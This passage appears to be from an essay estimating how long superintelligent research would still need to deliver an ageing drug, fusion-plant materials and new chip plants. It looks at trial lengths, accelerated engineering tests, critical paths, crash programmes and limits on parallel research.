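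Two recent results show how quickly a drug can change these scores. JST's *Four-month oral administration of PAI-1 inhibitor* (2026) reports that relatively healthy older people became two to three years younger by a Japanese team's measures after taking an experimental drug for four months. In the rentosertib trial, 42 of the 71 patients gave blood for six clocks built by different groups, and the treated patients scored younger than those taking placebo on all six. The difference was largest in the group taking 30 mg twice a day, where it was 2.7 to 3.5 years on clocks trained on age after four weeks of treatment.

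Insilico's researchers acknowledge that they can't yet distinguish slower ageing from healthier lungs, since lung inflammation also changes proteins in the blood. The dose that moved the clocks most was not the one that helped the lungs most. This could mean that the clocks measure something beyond the lungs, but with only about ten patients per group, it could easily be chance. The size of the change, three years in four weeks, is also suspicious. A drug that only slowed ageing could prevent at most four weeks of it in that time, so either rentosertib reverses ageing or the clocks respond to something else.

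Getting a surrogate endpoint accepted is also slow. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to qualify bone density for osteoporosis trials. She blames scattered data, weak funding and an opaque approval process more than the science. AI with access to the data might well do the analysis in weeks. But the data needed to qualify a surrogate for ageing don't exist, because no one has completed a trial of a drug that is known to slow human ageing.

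### A range for the ageing drug

The length of the main trial depends on whether the drug slows ageing or reverses it. In adults, the risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years of age. If a drug slows ageing by 20%, people who take it for five years end up biologically one year younger than they would have been, and their risk of dying is only about 8% lower. Because the benefit starts at zero and builds up, a short trial is very inefficient.

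We can use the event formula to estimate how many people a trial would need. For the table, we assume that 4% of untreated participants die or develop a major disease of old age each year, and that the risk of these diseases follows the same eight-year rule.

| Effect of the drug | 3-year trial | 5-year trial | 10-year trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows ageing by 20% | 520,000 people | 110,000 | 14,000 |
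| Slows ageing by 50% | 83,000 | 18,000 | 2,200 |
| Makes people 5 years younger at once | 2,300 | 1,400 | 700 |

If a drug slows ageing, doubling the length of its trial cuts the number of participants needed to an eighth. The long-planned TAME trial would follow 3,000 people for six years to test whether the diabetes drug metformin delays the diseases of old age. By this estimate, a trial of that size would have a fair chance of detecting a drug that cut risk by a fifth from the start, but would miss one that halved the rate of ageing.

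The ranges below cover the time from the start of superintelligent research to an approved drug, assuming that at least one of the first candidates works.

| Step | Years with the slow outcome | Years with an accepted surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Find candidates and test them in animals | 1–3 | 1–3 |
| First human trials and choice of dose | 0.5–2 | 0.5–2 |
| Recruit for the main trial | 0.5–2 | 0.25–1 |
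| Follow participants | 3–10 | 1–2 |
| Analyse and approve | 0.5–1 | 0.25–1 |
| **Total** | **about 6–18** | **about 3–9** |

At the low end, AI finds candidates in weeks and animal safety tests take most of the first year. The high end leaves time for a lifespan study in middle-aged mice. Three years of human follow-up is enough only if the drug slows ageing by about half and some 80,000 people join, somewhat more than the roughly 68,000 women who enrolled in the Women's Health Initiative trials in the 1990s. Ten years would be enough to detect a 20% slowing with a more ordinary number of people. Measuring a surrogate endpoint instead might take months, but regulators would probably want at least a year of safety data on a drug that healthy people would take for decades.

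Either range could be too high or too low. If a drug immediately made people five years younger, a one-year trial with about 7,000 people could show that it works, which would cut the slow-outcome total to about four years. If all the first candidates failed, a new round would add most of the total again.

The surrogate column also assumes that regulators will accept a surrogate, which nobody can count on at the start. Researchers could test the clocks on stored blood from old trials of drugs that lengthened lives, and strong agreement with the trial results might persuade a regulator. Otherwise researchers would have to finish a slow trial before a surrogate could shorten any others, and the first ageing drug would take 6 to 18 years. Even if a regulator approved a drug on a surrogate after three years, we wouldn't know whether it slowed ageing until researchers had followed the people taking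 it for several more years.

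## Long-duration tests in engineering

Machines age too, and some of their failures take years to appear. A turbine blade can pass every factory check and still break in its eighth year, so however quickly AI designed the blade, its maker needs evidence about the eighth year before selling it. Engineers shorten the wait by testing under harsher conditions than normal use or by testing many copies at once. Either method can save years, but both give wrong results if the product fails in a way nobody expected.

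### Slow failures and how long they take to test

| Process | What happens | Typical length of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Creep | Hot metal under a steady load stretches and finally breaks | Up to 100,000 hours (11 years) |
| Fatigue | Repeated loading makes a crack grow | Days to years, depending on the loading speed |
| Corrosion | Water, air or coolant attacks the surface | Months in a laboratory, decades outdoors |
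| Battery ageing | Side reactions use up the lithium | Months of charging, years of storage |
| Radiation damage | Neutrons knock atoms out of place and turn some into other elements | 2 to 4 years, plus about 2 years of examination |

The longest records are for creep. In 1966, Japan's National Institute for Materials Science (NIMS) took over a project to find the stress that each Japanese heat-resistant steel can bear for 100,000 hours. Industry uses the data to set safe stresses, and NIMS has kept about 12,000 of the broken specimens (NIMS, 2024). One of its tests began in June 1969 and became the longest on record in February 2011, when it passed the 356,463 hours of a Siemens test (NIMS, 2011). The test ran at 400 °C, with one break of a year when the laboratory replaced its equipment, according to Guinness World Records' *Longest-running material creep test*.

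Few materials have such long records. *Use of the Wilshire Equations to Correlate and Extrapolate Creep Data* collects 420 measurements of how long it takes to break Inconel 617, a nickel alloy for very hot parts. Of these, 386 are under 10,000 hours and the longest is 43,706 hours. A designer who needs the 100,000-hour strength has to extrapolate to more than twice the length of the longest test.

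Engineers often do this with the Larson–Miller parameter:

P = T × (C + log₁₀ t)

T is the temperature in kelvins, t is the time to breaking in hours, and C is a constant, usually about 20. At a given stress, the metal breaks when P reaches a fixed value, so a hotter test takes less time. With C at 20, a part that would last 100,000 hours at 600 °C breaks after about 4,400 hours at 650 °C, or 270 hours at 700 °C. But if C is actually 15, a part that breaks after 270 hours at 700 °C would last only 27,000 hours at 600 °C. The 4,400-hour test would overestimate the part's life by a factor of only about two, so a longer test at a milder temperature gives a safer estimate.

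The formula also assumes that the metal's internal structure doesn't change in some new way later. In several steels with about 12% chromium, a coarse compound slowly replaces the fine particles that strengthen the metal. After tens of thousands of hours, these steels were weaker than expected from short tests.

Fatigue tests are easier to speed up because fatigue depends mainly on the number of load cycles. The *Catalogue of NIMS fatigue data sheets* reports that NIMS has extended its basic fatigue tests from ten million to ten billion cycles. Ten billion cycles take over three years at 100 per second, but only six days on an ultrasonic machine at 20,000 per second. Loading this fast can heat the metal and leaves little time for corrosion inside the cracks.

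A specimen's history also affects how long it lasts in a test. After two Comet airliners broke up in 1954, investigators put a third in a water tank and simulated flights by pressurising the cabin every few minutes. The cabin burst after about 3,000 real and simulated flights. The manufacturer's test section had lasted more than 15,000, because an earlier test at high pressure had strengthened the metal.

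Batteries age both with use and with time. Suppose a car battery has to last 15 years and 1,500 full charges. At four hours per cycle, a laboratory can complete the charges in 250 days. But the battery also deteriorates while the car is parked, and the laboratory has to use heat to speed up that deterioration.

### Speeding up a test with heat

Many chemical reactions speed up with temperature according to the Arrhenius formula:

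acceleration = exp[(E / k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

E is the activation energy, the energy barrier to a reaction, in electronvolts (eV). Boltzmann's constant, k, is 0.0000862 eV per kelvin, and both temperatures are in kelvins. If E is 0.7 eV, the reaction runs about 96 times faster in a test at 85 °C than in normal use at 25 °C, so 38 days of testing are equivalent to about ten years of use.

A small error in E can greatly change the estimated lifetime because E is in the exponent. If the true value is 0.5 eV, the test runs only 26 times faster than normal use, so 38 days of testing represent 2.7 years. Engineers can estimate E by testing at several temperatures and comparing the lifetimes. The lower-temperature tests are the most informative about normal use, but they take the longest. At 55 °C and 0.7 eV, a failure that would take ten years in normal use takes about ten months to appear.

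A product can also fail in two ways. Suppose that at 85 °C one reaction ruins it in 38 days and another would take 380. If their activation energies are 1.0 and 0.4 eV respectively, the first reaction would take about 70 years at 25 °C, but the second would take only 14. An engineer who saw only the first failure at 85 °C would therefore predict that the product would last 70 years at 25 °C, when it would actually last 14.

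Heat can also cause failures that never happen in use, for example by softening a plastic that would stay hard at room temperature. And it can hide real failures, such as the deposits of metallic lithium that can form inside a lithium-ion battery when it is charged in the cold.

More precise measurement can shorten battery tests without extra heat. Jeff Dahn's laboratory in Canada measures the tiny losses in each charging cycle accurately enough to compare batteries within weeks instead of waiting for them to fail. These losses are the engineering version of a surrogate endpoint. Superintelligent research could probably find many more such early signs, but someone would still have to check them against long tests, because some batteries decline slowly for years and then fail quickly.

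### Tests in which nothing fails

Suppose a customer wants a component with fewer than one failure per million hours. Running one unit for a million hours would take 114 years, but many units can share the hours. If none of them fails, the total needed is:

unit-hours = −ln(1 − C) / λ

C is the desired confidence and λ is the failure rate to rule out. At 95% confidence, the numerator is about 3, so the test requires about 3 million unit-hours, which is equivalent to running 1,000 units for 125 days.

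More units can replace time in this way only if the failure rate is constant, as it roughly is for accidents like lightning strikes. It doesn't work for wear, because a thousand brake pads could all survive 125 days and still all wear out in their third year. In a common model of wear, the expected number of early failures grows with the cube of time, so halving the length of the test takes eight times as many units. Replacing a ten-year test with one of 125 days would take about 25,000 times as many units, and the engineer would have to know in advance that the cube rule held. Measuring how much thickness each pad had lost would be far more useful.

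*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the constant-rate formula to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would take 12.5 years. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would take the fleet 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the fleet could show that its injury rate was no higher in about two months, if it had no injuries in that time.

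These are throughput problems, so a bigger fleet solves them. Ten thousand cars could drive 275 million miles in about six weeks. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, passed 100 million miles without a human driver in 2025, mostly by carrying passengers. However, a major software change could alter the failure rate, and miles driven with the old version would then be weak evidence about the new one.

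### Qualifying nuclear fuel

Nuclear fuel has to withstand years of heat and radiation without releasing radioactive material. TRISO fuel consists of uranium grains the size of poppy seeds, each with several protective coatings. The US programme to qualify it began in 2002. The first batch was in a test reactor from December 2006 to November 2009, and none of its roughly 300,000 particles failed. By the zero-failure formula, this puts the failure rate below about one in 100,000.

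The last batch came out of the reactor in July 2020. The programme took so long partly because it tested batches in sequence, from fuel made on laboratory equipment to fuel made at industrial scale. After each irradiation, technicians examined the fuel and heated some of it to temperatures it might reach in an accident. Better planning could have shortened the gaps between rounds, but each main round of irradiation took two to four years.

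Oak Ridge National Laboratory shortens the irradiation itself by testing pieces of fuel so small that heat escapes easily, which lets the uranium split faster without overheating the fuel. Tests on these pieces can show how the material changes, but not how a full-length rod bends or rubs against its neighbours, so the final test still needs full-size fuel.

### Plans for testing fusion materials

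Most fusion designs use deuterium and tritium, the two heavy forms of hydrogen, as fuel. Fusing them produces very energetic neutrons, which damage the reactor's materials. Engineers measure this damage in displacements per atom (dpa), the average number of times each atom gets knocked out of place. *IFMIF-DONES* (Monasterio-Guillot and Ibarra, 2025) gives about 1 dpa for the whole life of ITER, the international experimental reactor in France, and 20 dpa for one year at full power in a demonstration power plant. The neutrons also create helium inside the steel, which can make it brittle. Fission reactors produce a different ratio of helium to displacements than fusion does, so decades of experience with them only partly show how steel would hold up in a fusion plant.

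No existing neutron source matches these conditions. The most advanced project is IFMIF-DONES, near Granada, Spain, where an accelerator will fire deuterium nuclei into flowing liquid lithium to produce suitable neutrons. *DONES performance, experimental capabilities and perspectives* (Ibarra, Królas and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan to reach full power in 2034, produce the first irradiated samples before 2040 and build a much fuller database during the 2040s.

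Under that schedule, work on the main building was due to start in 2025. The local council granted the building permit in June 2026, and IFMIF-DONES (2026) then gave August as the start date for construction. IFMIF-DONES says the programme is on schedule, but the later start leaves less room for delays before 2034.

| Alternative | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Fission reactors | Large samples, available now | Wrong amount of helium |
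| Ion beams | A high dose within days | Damage only a very thin layer, and much faster than in a plant |
| Proton beams | About the right amount of helium | Samples still too thin for many tests |
| A-FNS, Japan | Same principle as DONES | No formal schedule |
| Fusion Prototypical Neutron Source, US | Neutrons of the right energy | Government still reviewing the need for it |
| Volumetric Neutron Source, US | Could test whole components | Still at an early planning stage |

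Horton and Lanctot (2026), in *Fusion Energy Sciences Program & Facilities*, estimate that the first American source would cost $0.75 billion and the second $0.5 to $1.5 billion. These are small sums for an economy transformed by AI, so a lack of money needn't cause the delay. Monasterio-Guillot and Ibarra say a second accelerator would double the pace at DONES from 2035.

### What models of radiation damage can replace

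Computers can simulate quite well the first moments after a neutron hits steel, because they last only trillionths of a second. It is harder to simulate how displaced atoms and helium then drift through the metal for years. Simulating every atom requires time steps of about a millionth of a billionth of a second, so one year would take about 3 × 10²² steps. Researchers therefore use a chain of simpler models, and an error in one carries into the next.

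A superintelligence could probably build a much better chain and combine it with data from ion beams and fission reactors. It could then reject weak alloys, fill in results between test temperatures and plan fewer irradiations. It would still need measurements at high dose with the right amount of helium, because irradiation can have unexpected effects. In 1967, for example, researchers reported that steel from a British fast reactor had filled with tiny holes, which make the metal swell. Horton and Lanctot list the lack of validated models for predicting the lifetime of fusion materials as an open problem.

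### A range for the fusion plant's materials

The draft programme in Ibarra and colleagues' paper has five rounds, each ending with about two years of dismantling, shipping and examination. One round irradiates one or two steels for two years, to at least 20 dpa, to test their basic properties. A later round lasts four years before examination, reaches 50 dpa and includes welds. The long case below uses these two rounds in sequence.

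The short case assumes 20 dpa is enough for a first plant. Focusing the beam on a small volume gives at least 23 dpa per full-power year, or about 16 per calendar year if the machine runs 70% of the time. On-site robots might examine the samples in six months, though nobody has shown this.

| Step | Short case (years) | Long case (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Irradiate to 20 dpa | 1.25 | 2 |
| Examine the samples | 0.5 | 2 |
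| Irradiate improved steel and welds to 50 dpa | not needed | 4 |
| Examine the samples | not needed | 2 |
| **Total with a source already running** | **about 2** | **about 10** |
| Wait for a source | 0 | 8 |
| **Total** | **about 2** | **about 18** |

The wait would be eight years if superintelligent research started now and DONES kept to its schedule. It would be shorter if the research started later or if AI could get a source built faster. If a steel failed, another round would add two to four years. A second accelerator could cut the first irradiation to under eight months.

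### Deploying early and replacing often

DONES would damage steel at about the same rate as the power plant, so its main advantage is that engineers can use it before a plant exists. Someone in a hurry could instead build the plant first and use it as the test. Engineers would initially limit the wall to a low dose, then remove samples and raise the limit if the samples were sound. Operators of fission reactors already do something similar with samples of vessel steel, which they place closer to the core so that the samples age faster than the vessel.

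The U.S. Department of Energy's *Fusion Science and Technology Roadmap* (2026) aims for a pilot plant in the 2030s and commercial fusion by the mid-2030s. DONES will have few high-dose results by then, so the first plants would probably need walls that operators could replace often. Frequent replacement is expensive. If a wall lasts one year and takes six months to change, the plant runs two-thirds of the time. A wall that lasts two and a half years would raise this to 83%.

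RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* argues for deploying driverless cars early. Kalra and David Groves found that introducing the cars when they are only just better than human drivers, rather than waiting until they are nearly perfect, could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. But showing that the cars are better first requires driving the number of miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated.

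Early deployment suits parts that are easy to inspect and replace and that do little damage when they fail. A fusion plant's inner wall might qualify because a leak would stop the reaction. The leak could still release radioactive tritium inside the plant, however. The main vessel and the magnets are much harder to replace, so they need a larger safety margin or better evidence from the start. Early deployment suits dams and airliners poorly, because their first failure can kill hundreds of people.

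Rapid construction also risks repeating an undetected flaw. If an automated industry built a thousand fusion plants in two years with the same steel, a flaw that appeared in the third year of operation would affect them all. Running a few plants for three years before building the rest would reveal the flaw. The first working plant could then come before full qualification, but widespread use would be delayed by about three years.

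## Steps that must wait for one another

Building the first fusion plants while engineers are still testing the steel saves time. How much time an overlap saves depends on what else in the project has to wait. Planners work this out with the critical path method, which DuPont and Remington Rand developed in the late 1950s.

### Finding the critical path

A planner lists every step, how long it takes and which other steps must finish before it can start. From this list, the planner works out the earliest time each step can finish. The latest of these is the shortest time the project can take, and the critical path is the chain of dependent steps whose durations add up to it.

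Suppose a new product needs a design, a prototype, a long test, a redesign and a second test. Its factory takes two years to build, and construction can begin after the first test. The last three columns show the month in which each step ends.

| Step | Waits for | Length (months) | Today | Design and redesign 100 times faster | Faster design, and factory started after the prototype |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
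| Design | nothing | 12 | 12 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Prototype | design | 6 | 18 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| First test | prototype | 18 | 36 | 24.1 | 24.1 |
| Redesign | first test | 6 | 42 | 24.2 | 24.2 |
| Second test | redesign | 18 | 60 | 42.2 | 42.2 |
| Factory | first test | 24 | 60 | 48.1 | 30.1 |
| **Whole project** | | | **60** | **48** | **42** |

Today the project takes 60 months, as do both the chain of steps through the second test and the chain through the factory. Faster thinking removes nearly 18 months of design work but shortens the project by only 12 months, because the redesign isn't on the factory's chain. Starting the factory early would save no time today, since the second test would still end in month 60, but it would save six months once AI has shortened the design work.

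Starting the factory early is risky because the redesign might change what it has to make, but in this example the risk is fairly low. The factory would be ready 12 months before the second test ends, so the builders could spend up to a year altering it without delaying the project. If they had to scrap it and start again after the redesign, they would lose the money spent on it, but the project would take 48 months, the same as if they had waited.

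Uncertainty makes a project with many parallel chains slower than the average time for each chain suggests. If two chains are each equally likely to take 12 or 24 months, each takes 18 on average, but the slower of the two takes 21 on average. With ten such chains, the project will almost certainly take 24 months.

### From one project to a whole field

A technology may need several projects in sequence, each building on the one before. The same reasoning then gives a minimum for the whole field:

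total time ≥ number of dependent generations × shortest time per generation

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time for one cycle of improvement the generation time. Ten times as many laboratories would finish more projects in each generation, but the number of generations would stay the same. Ord's examples for AI range from seconds for redesigning the software around a model, to months for improving how developers train one, to decades for inventing a successor to the most advanced chip-printing machines. He thinks AI could shorten many of these cycles substantially, but that each probably has a minimum length.

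The number of generations depends on what counts as one. Between 1971 and 2022, chipmakers went from what they called a 10-micrometre process to a 3-nanometre one in about twenty steps, or one every two and a half years. In that time, the makers of chip-printing machines made only about five major changes to the light or optics they used. A batch of advanced chips takes about three months to pass through a plant. If each generation needed three batches in sequence, twenty generations would take 15 years and five would take less than four.

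Not every generation of chipmaking machines was necessary. The industry spent years developing machines that used light with a wavelength of 157 nanometres. Intel dropped them from its plans in 2003, and chipmakers got finer detail from the older 193-nanometre light by putting water between the lens and the chip. But Intel later tried to fit an unusually large improvement into its 10-nanometre process, which arrived about three years late.

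Sometimes a step waits for an earlier one because the next team needs to know a result, such as whether an alloy cracks. The team can then guess the answer, or prepare for several, and start at once. Guessing doesn't help when the team needs something that doesn't exist yet, such as a sample, a purer material or a more accurate machine. A field's minimum number of generations therefore depends mostly on the things its researchers need to have.

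There is no accepted way to measure this depth. Long chains of patent citations are easy to count, but an inventor may cite a patent without having needed it, or need a tool that no patent mentions. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. The list suggests that many inventions came soon after their prerequisites were in place, but it doesn't show how many layers of prerequisites there were.

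### What it costs to save time

As in the earlier example of fifty teams, researchers can save time by trying several approaches together. Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, worked out what this costs. In his simplest model, every approach costs the same, takes one period and has the same independent chance of success. With ten approaches that each have a 20% chance, the chance that at least one works is 89%, whatever the schedule. The average time and cost follow from his formulas:

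| Schedule | Average time (periods) | Average cost (in approaches tried) |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Two at a time | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Five at a time | 1.3 | 6.6 |
| All ten at once | 1 | 10 |

Saving the first two periods costs very little, because the team would probably have tried most of those approaches anyway. Saving the last third of a period costs as much as 3.4 extra approaches. A team that tries everything at once also can't use what it learns from one attempt to improve the next. Scherer concludes that parallel work is worth more when success would bring larger benefits, so a rich society that badly wanted a technology would try many approaches together. But the shortest time in the table is one period, even with unlimited money.

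These results come from a model. Real data on the trade-off are harder to get because nobody runs the same project at two speeds. Williamson, writing about military purchasing, cites a 1962 finding by Merton Peck and Scherer that the weapons programmes with the longest delays also tended to have the largest cost overruns. Difficult projects are probably both late and expensive, so this finding doesn't mean that hurrying is cheap.

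*The Time-Cost Trade-Off Function, Overlapping Stages, and the Timing Decision* (Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues, 1971) examined 29 new products. It measured how cost varied with speed and how far firms overlapped the stages of a project, and it compared each project's actual duration with the most profitable one. That comparison relied on managers' estimates, which are a weak guide to speeds no firm has tried.

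Better organization can save both time and money. *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States* (Mansfield 1988) uses data from 125 firms. American firms took longer than Japanese firms to bring out a new product or process, by 6% according to the American firms and 18% according to the Japanese firms, and they also spent more. The Japanese advantage seemed to exist only for products based on technology from outside the firm, and Mansfield names overlapping stages as one possible reason. The gap is small compared with the tenfold speed-ups in forecasts about AI, but all of these firms worked at human speed.

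Armies also overlap development and production. *Concurrent Weapons Development and Production* (1988), a report by the US Congressional Budget Office, says this can bring a weapon into service sooner and may reduce overheads. When CNA, a research organization that advises the US Navy, later asked whether the practice makes weapons more expensive, it found few earlier studies, and those were inconclusive.

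### The Manhattan Project and Apollo

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, shows what happens when a government pays for nearly every kind of overlap. The US Army took charge in 1942. By the end of 1945 the project had spent about $2 billion, and at its peak it employed some 130,000 people. It built three large plants to enrich uranium by different methods, made plutonium in reactors as an alternative, and worked on two bomb designs. The plutonium route still had to go through several steps in order:

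| Event | Date | Months since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| First chain reaction, in Chicago | December 1942 | |
| Pilot reactor starts at Oak Ridge | November 1943 | 11 |
| First full-size reactor starts at Hanford | September 1944 | 11 |
| Hanford plutonium reaches the Los Alamos laboratory | February 1945 | 4 |
| Test of a plutonium bomb | July 1945 | 5 |

Workers began building the Hanford reactor in October 1943, before the pilot reactor had run. The gamble nearly failed because, within days of starting, the reactor shut down as xenon, a product of fission, absorbed its neutrons. DuPont's engineers had included about 500 more fuel channels than the physicists thought necessary, and the extra fuel overcame the problem.

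Work on the bomb itself could not get as far before its materials were available. In April 1944, physicists at Los Alamos received the first plutonium from the pilot reactor and found that it split spontaneously too often for the simpler bomb design. The chemist Glenn Seaborg had warned the year before that this might happen, but the laboratory needed a sample to find out how serious the problem was. A small group was already working on the other design, so Los Alamos could switch to it that summer.

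Apollo took longer, eight years and two months from President Kennedy's proposal of a Moon landing in May 1961 to the landing in July 1969. The programme cost about $25 billion and employed roughly 400,000 people at its peak. In late 1962 its manager, Brainerd Holmes, wanted about $400 million more, roughly a tenth of NASA's annual budget, to bring the first landing forward by several months, but Kennedy didn't ask Congress for the money.

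NASA compared three ways of reaching the Moon on paper and chose one in 1962, so it didn't have to build three sets of spacecraft. NASA also cut the number of test flights. It had planned to add the Saturn V rocket's stages one at a time, each only after the previous one had worked in flight, but instead it flew the complete rocket on the first launch, in 1967, and put astronauts on the third. This worked partly because engineers had already fired each stage on the ground. The Soviet Union never fired the complete first stage of its Moon rocket, the N1, on the ground, and all four N1 launches between 1969 and 1972 failed.

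Both American programmes began with the main scientific principles already known, and people remember them because they succeeded. The United States also greatly increased spending on cancer research after 1971, and some supporters hoped to conquer cancer by 1976, but more money could not make up for the biology that researchers did not yet understand. Crash programmes are therefore good evidence of how much money can shorten a chain of steps only when planners already know what the steps are.

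### Could limits on parallel research delay a singularity?

AI could increase the number of researchers far more than any crash programme has. Economists' models usually set no limit on how much the extra researchers can speed up progress. In the equation from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, with λ at 0.75, a sudden ten-million-fold increase in research effort would make progress about 180,000 times faster, which is a normal year's progress in about three minutes.

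Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that no such speed is possible with today's tools. In these models, a technological singularity is growth so fast that technology would reach infinity at a finite date. Trammell gives the example of a team of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No matter how many of today's engineers joined the team, they couldn't do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

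He therefore adds what he calls parallelization technology, which covers everything that helps people or AIs divide work, coordinate it and combine the results. An accurate simulator of the factory, for example, would let engineers test many changes at once. Useful research effort is then either the effort available or the effort that present methods can put to use, whichever is smaller. The outcome depends on how fast those methods improve.

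| Improvement in methods for parallel work | Result after AI automates research |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as the growth in research effort | Progress explodes, as in the usual models |
| Faster than technology in general, but slower than research effort | Progress explodes more slowly |
| Only enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Progress may become faster, but doesn't keep accelerating |

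This weakens a common argument for an explosion in AI research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), for example, concludes from past data that the feedback from better AI could overcome diminishing returns. Trammell accepts that such data are informative because an explosion in his model also requires AI algorithms to improve faster than the research effort put into them. But he thinks we also need to know how quickly parallel methods improve, which hardly anyone has studied. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) likewise warns that extra researchers may duplicate work or struggle to divide the most valuable tasks.

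Even in AI research, where the experiments run on computers, some calculations have to wait for earlier ones. A million AI researchers would also need to choose different plans and learn from one another's results. Copies of an AI may do this more easily than people, because they can share code and records without years of education. Trammell expects this to bring a large but limited one-time increase in how many can work together. He also thinks shared biases could slow research, since a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Scherer had a similar worry about human teams, which tend to follow the ideas their organization's leaders favour.

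Ord reaches a related conclusion without assuming any limit on the number of researchers. If every trip around the loop takes at least some fixed time, only a finite number of trips fit before any date, and each adds a finite amount. Capabilities could then grow faster than exponentially, but they could not become infinite in a finite time. A singularity would require the time per trip to shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many trips to fit into a finite period.

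Neither argument gives a date for technological maturity, which requires only a finite number of advances. If the remaining technologies needed ten generations of one year each, a civilization could develop them in a decade without approaching a singularity. Trammell still thinks automating research will probably produce a technological explosion. His argument is most useful as a warning against models in which adding researchers always speeds up research.

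### Three ways around the limit

AI could also think faster, which would shorten work that can't be divided among more AIs. If a proof takes a thousand successive steps and a person needs a day for each, a mind a hundred times faster would finish in ten days. But speed may be harder to increase than the number of AIs. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) argues that many problems in reasoning and decision-making require steps done in sequence, which more parallel computing can't replace. Computer scientists widely believe that such problems exist, although they haven't proved it for the best-known class of them. Processor clock speeds have risen only modestly since the mid-2000s, and most performance gains have come from doing more calculations at once. A superintelligence might find algorithms with fewer steps, but it would still have to wait for the robot factory's tests, however fast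 it thought.

Another reply is that better researchers could skip generations, as chipmakers did with 157-nanometre light, or design several steps ahead without building the ones in between. The main danger of designing ahead is that mistakes accumulate. Suppose the design for each step works with probability r, every attempt takes one cycle, and failures teach nothing. A team can either build five steps one after another or design all five and build only the last.

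| Chance that each step's design works (r) | Average cycles, building every step | Average cycles, building only the fifth | Chance that one of 100 leaps made together works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.6 | 1.7 | nearly 100% |
| 70% | 7.1 | 6.0 | nearly 100% |
| 50% | 10 | 32 | 96% |

For a single team, leaping five steps is faster if r is above about 67%. Better reasoning and simulation would raise r, so superintelligent researchers should be able to leap further than people can. Parallel work can sometimes reduce depth too, as the last column shows. If a hundred teams each assumed different answers to the unknowns, one of them would probably be right even if r were only 50%.

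This works only if the teams' mistakes are independent and today's tools can build the fifth step. Physicists at Los Alamos could plan for several kinds of plutonium, but they couldn't test reactor-made plutonium until a reactor had made some.

Trammell suggests measuring the limits by giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined task, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and seeing when extra agents stop helping. This would provide some evidence about AI research. For physical technologies, experts would need to go through a field's history and mark which steps needed a physical product of the previous step.

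### The chains for the drug and the fusion plant

The earlier range for the ageing drug assumed that all five steps happen one after another. Researchers could instead recruit volunteers for the main trial during the first human trials, much as companies overlapped the phases of the Covid-19 vaccine trials. Recruitment would then add nothing to the total time, which would fall from about 6–18 years to 5–16 if the trial measures the slow outcome, or from 3–9 to about 3–8 if it uses an accepted surrogate. With the slow outcome, following the participants would still be the longest step.

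Europe's official fusion plan includes two more machines before commercial plants, the experimental reactor ITER and then a demonstration power station. The American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems plans one experimental machine, SPARC, before its first power station, ARC. If simulation were good enough, designers might go straight to a power station. The number of machines that must be built in sequence, including the first commercial plant, is therefore between one and three. The 2 to 18 years of materials testing can take place while these machines are designed and built, so it delays the first commercial plant only if it takes longer than that work.

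## How long factories, chip plants and power stations take to build

If the first commercial fusion plant comes at the end of a chain of one to three machines, its date depends heavily on how long each machine takes to build. The full lead time, from the decision to build to normal operation, covers design, permits, waiting for equipment, site work, and commissioning (testing and adjustment). Most published figures leave out at least one of these stages.

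### Chip plants by country

The best statistics are for chip plants. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) used an industry database to find that about 635 plants built on new sites between 1990 and 2020 took 682 days on average from the start of construction to the start of production. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* reproduces typical build times, including permits and design, from Exyte, an engineering company that has worked on nearly 300 chip plants.

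| Region | Construction to production, average 1990–2020 (months) | Before construction, Exyte (months) | Construction, Exyte (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 19 | | |
| South Korea | 20 | | |
| Taiwan | 21 | 6 | 13 |
| Europe (VerWey adds the Middle East) | 23 | 10 | 24 |
| China | 23 | | |
| United States (VerWey: all the Americas) | 24 | 14 | 24 |
| Southeast Asia (Exyte: Singapore and Malaysia) | 26 | 7 | 16 |

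American plants have become slower to build. They took an average of 665 days in the 1990s and 918 days between 2010 and 2020, though the later figure is based on only 22 plants. Taiwanese plants took an average of 642 days in the later period.

Permits explain part of the difference. CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction* cites a 2017 finding by presidential advisers that permits for a large American plant can take 12 to 18 months. Taiwanese crews also work around the clock. According to Semiconductor Digest, an Exyte executive put more weight on experience, saying that Taiwanese drawings leave out half of what a Western builder would need because the crews do the same job all the time. Hartware's *TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant* (2026) reports a similar effect at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips.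 TSMC's first Arizona plant took up to three years to build, but the company has since cut the usual time for a plant abroad from about six quarters to four or five.

### The large American projects

| Plant | Announced | State in late 2026 | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first plant | 2020 | Producing | Since late 2024 |
| TSMC Arizona, second plant | 2022 | Installing machines | Third quarter of 2027 |
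| Intel Fab 62, Arizona | 2021 | Installing machines | By the end of 2028 |
| Intel Ohio, first plant | 2022 | Putting up the frame | 2030 or 2031 |
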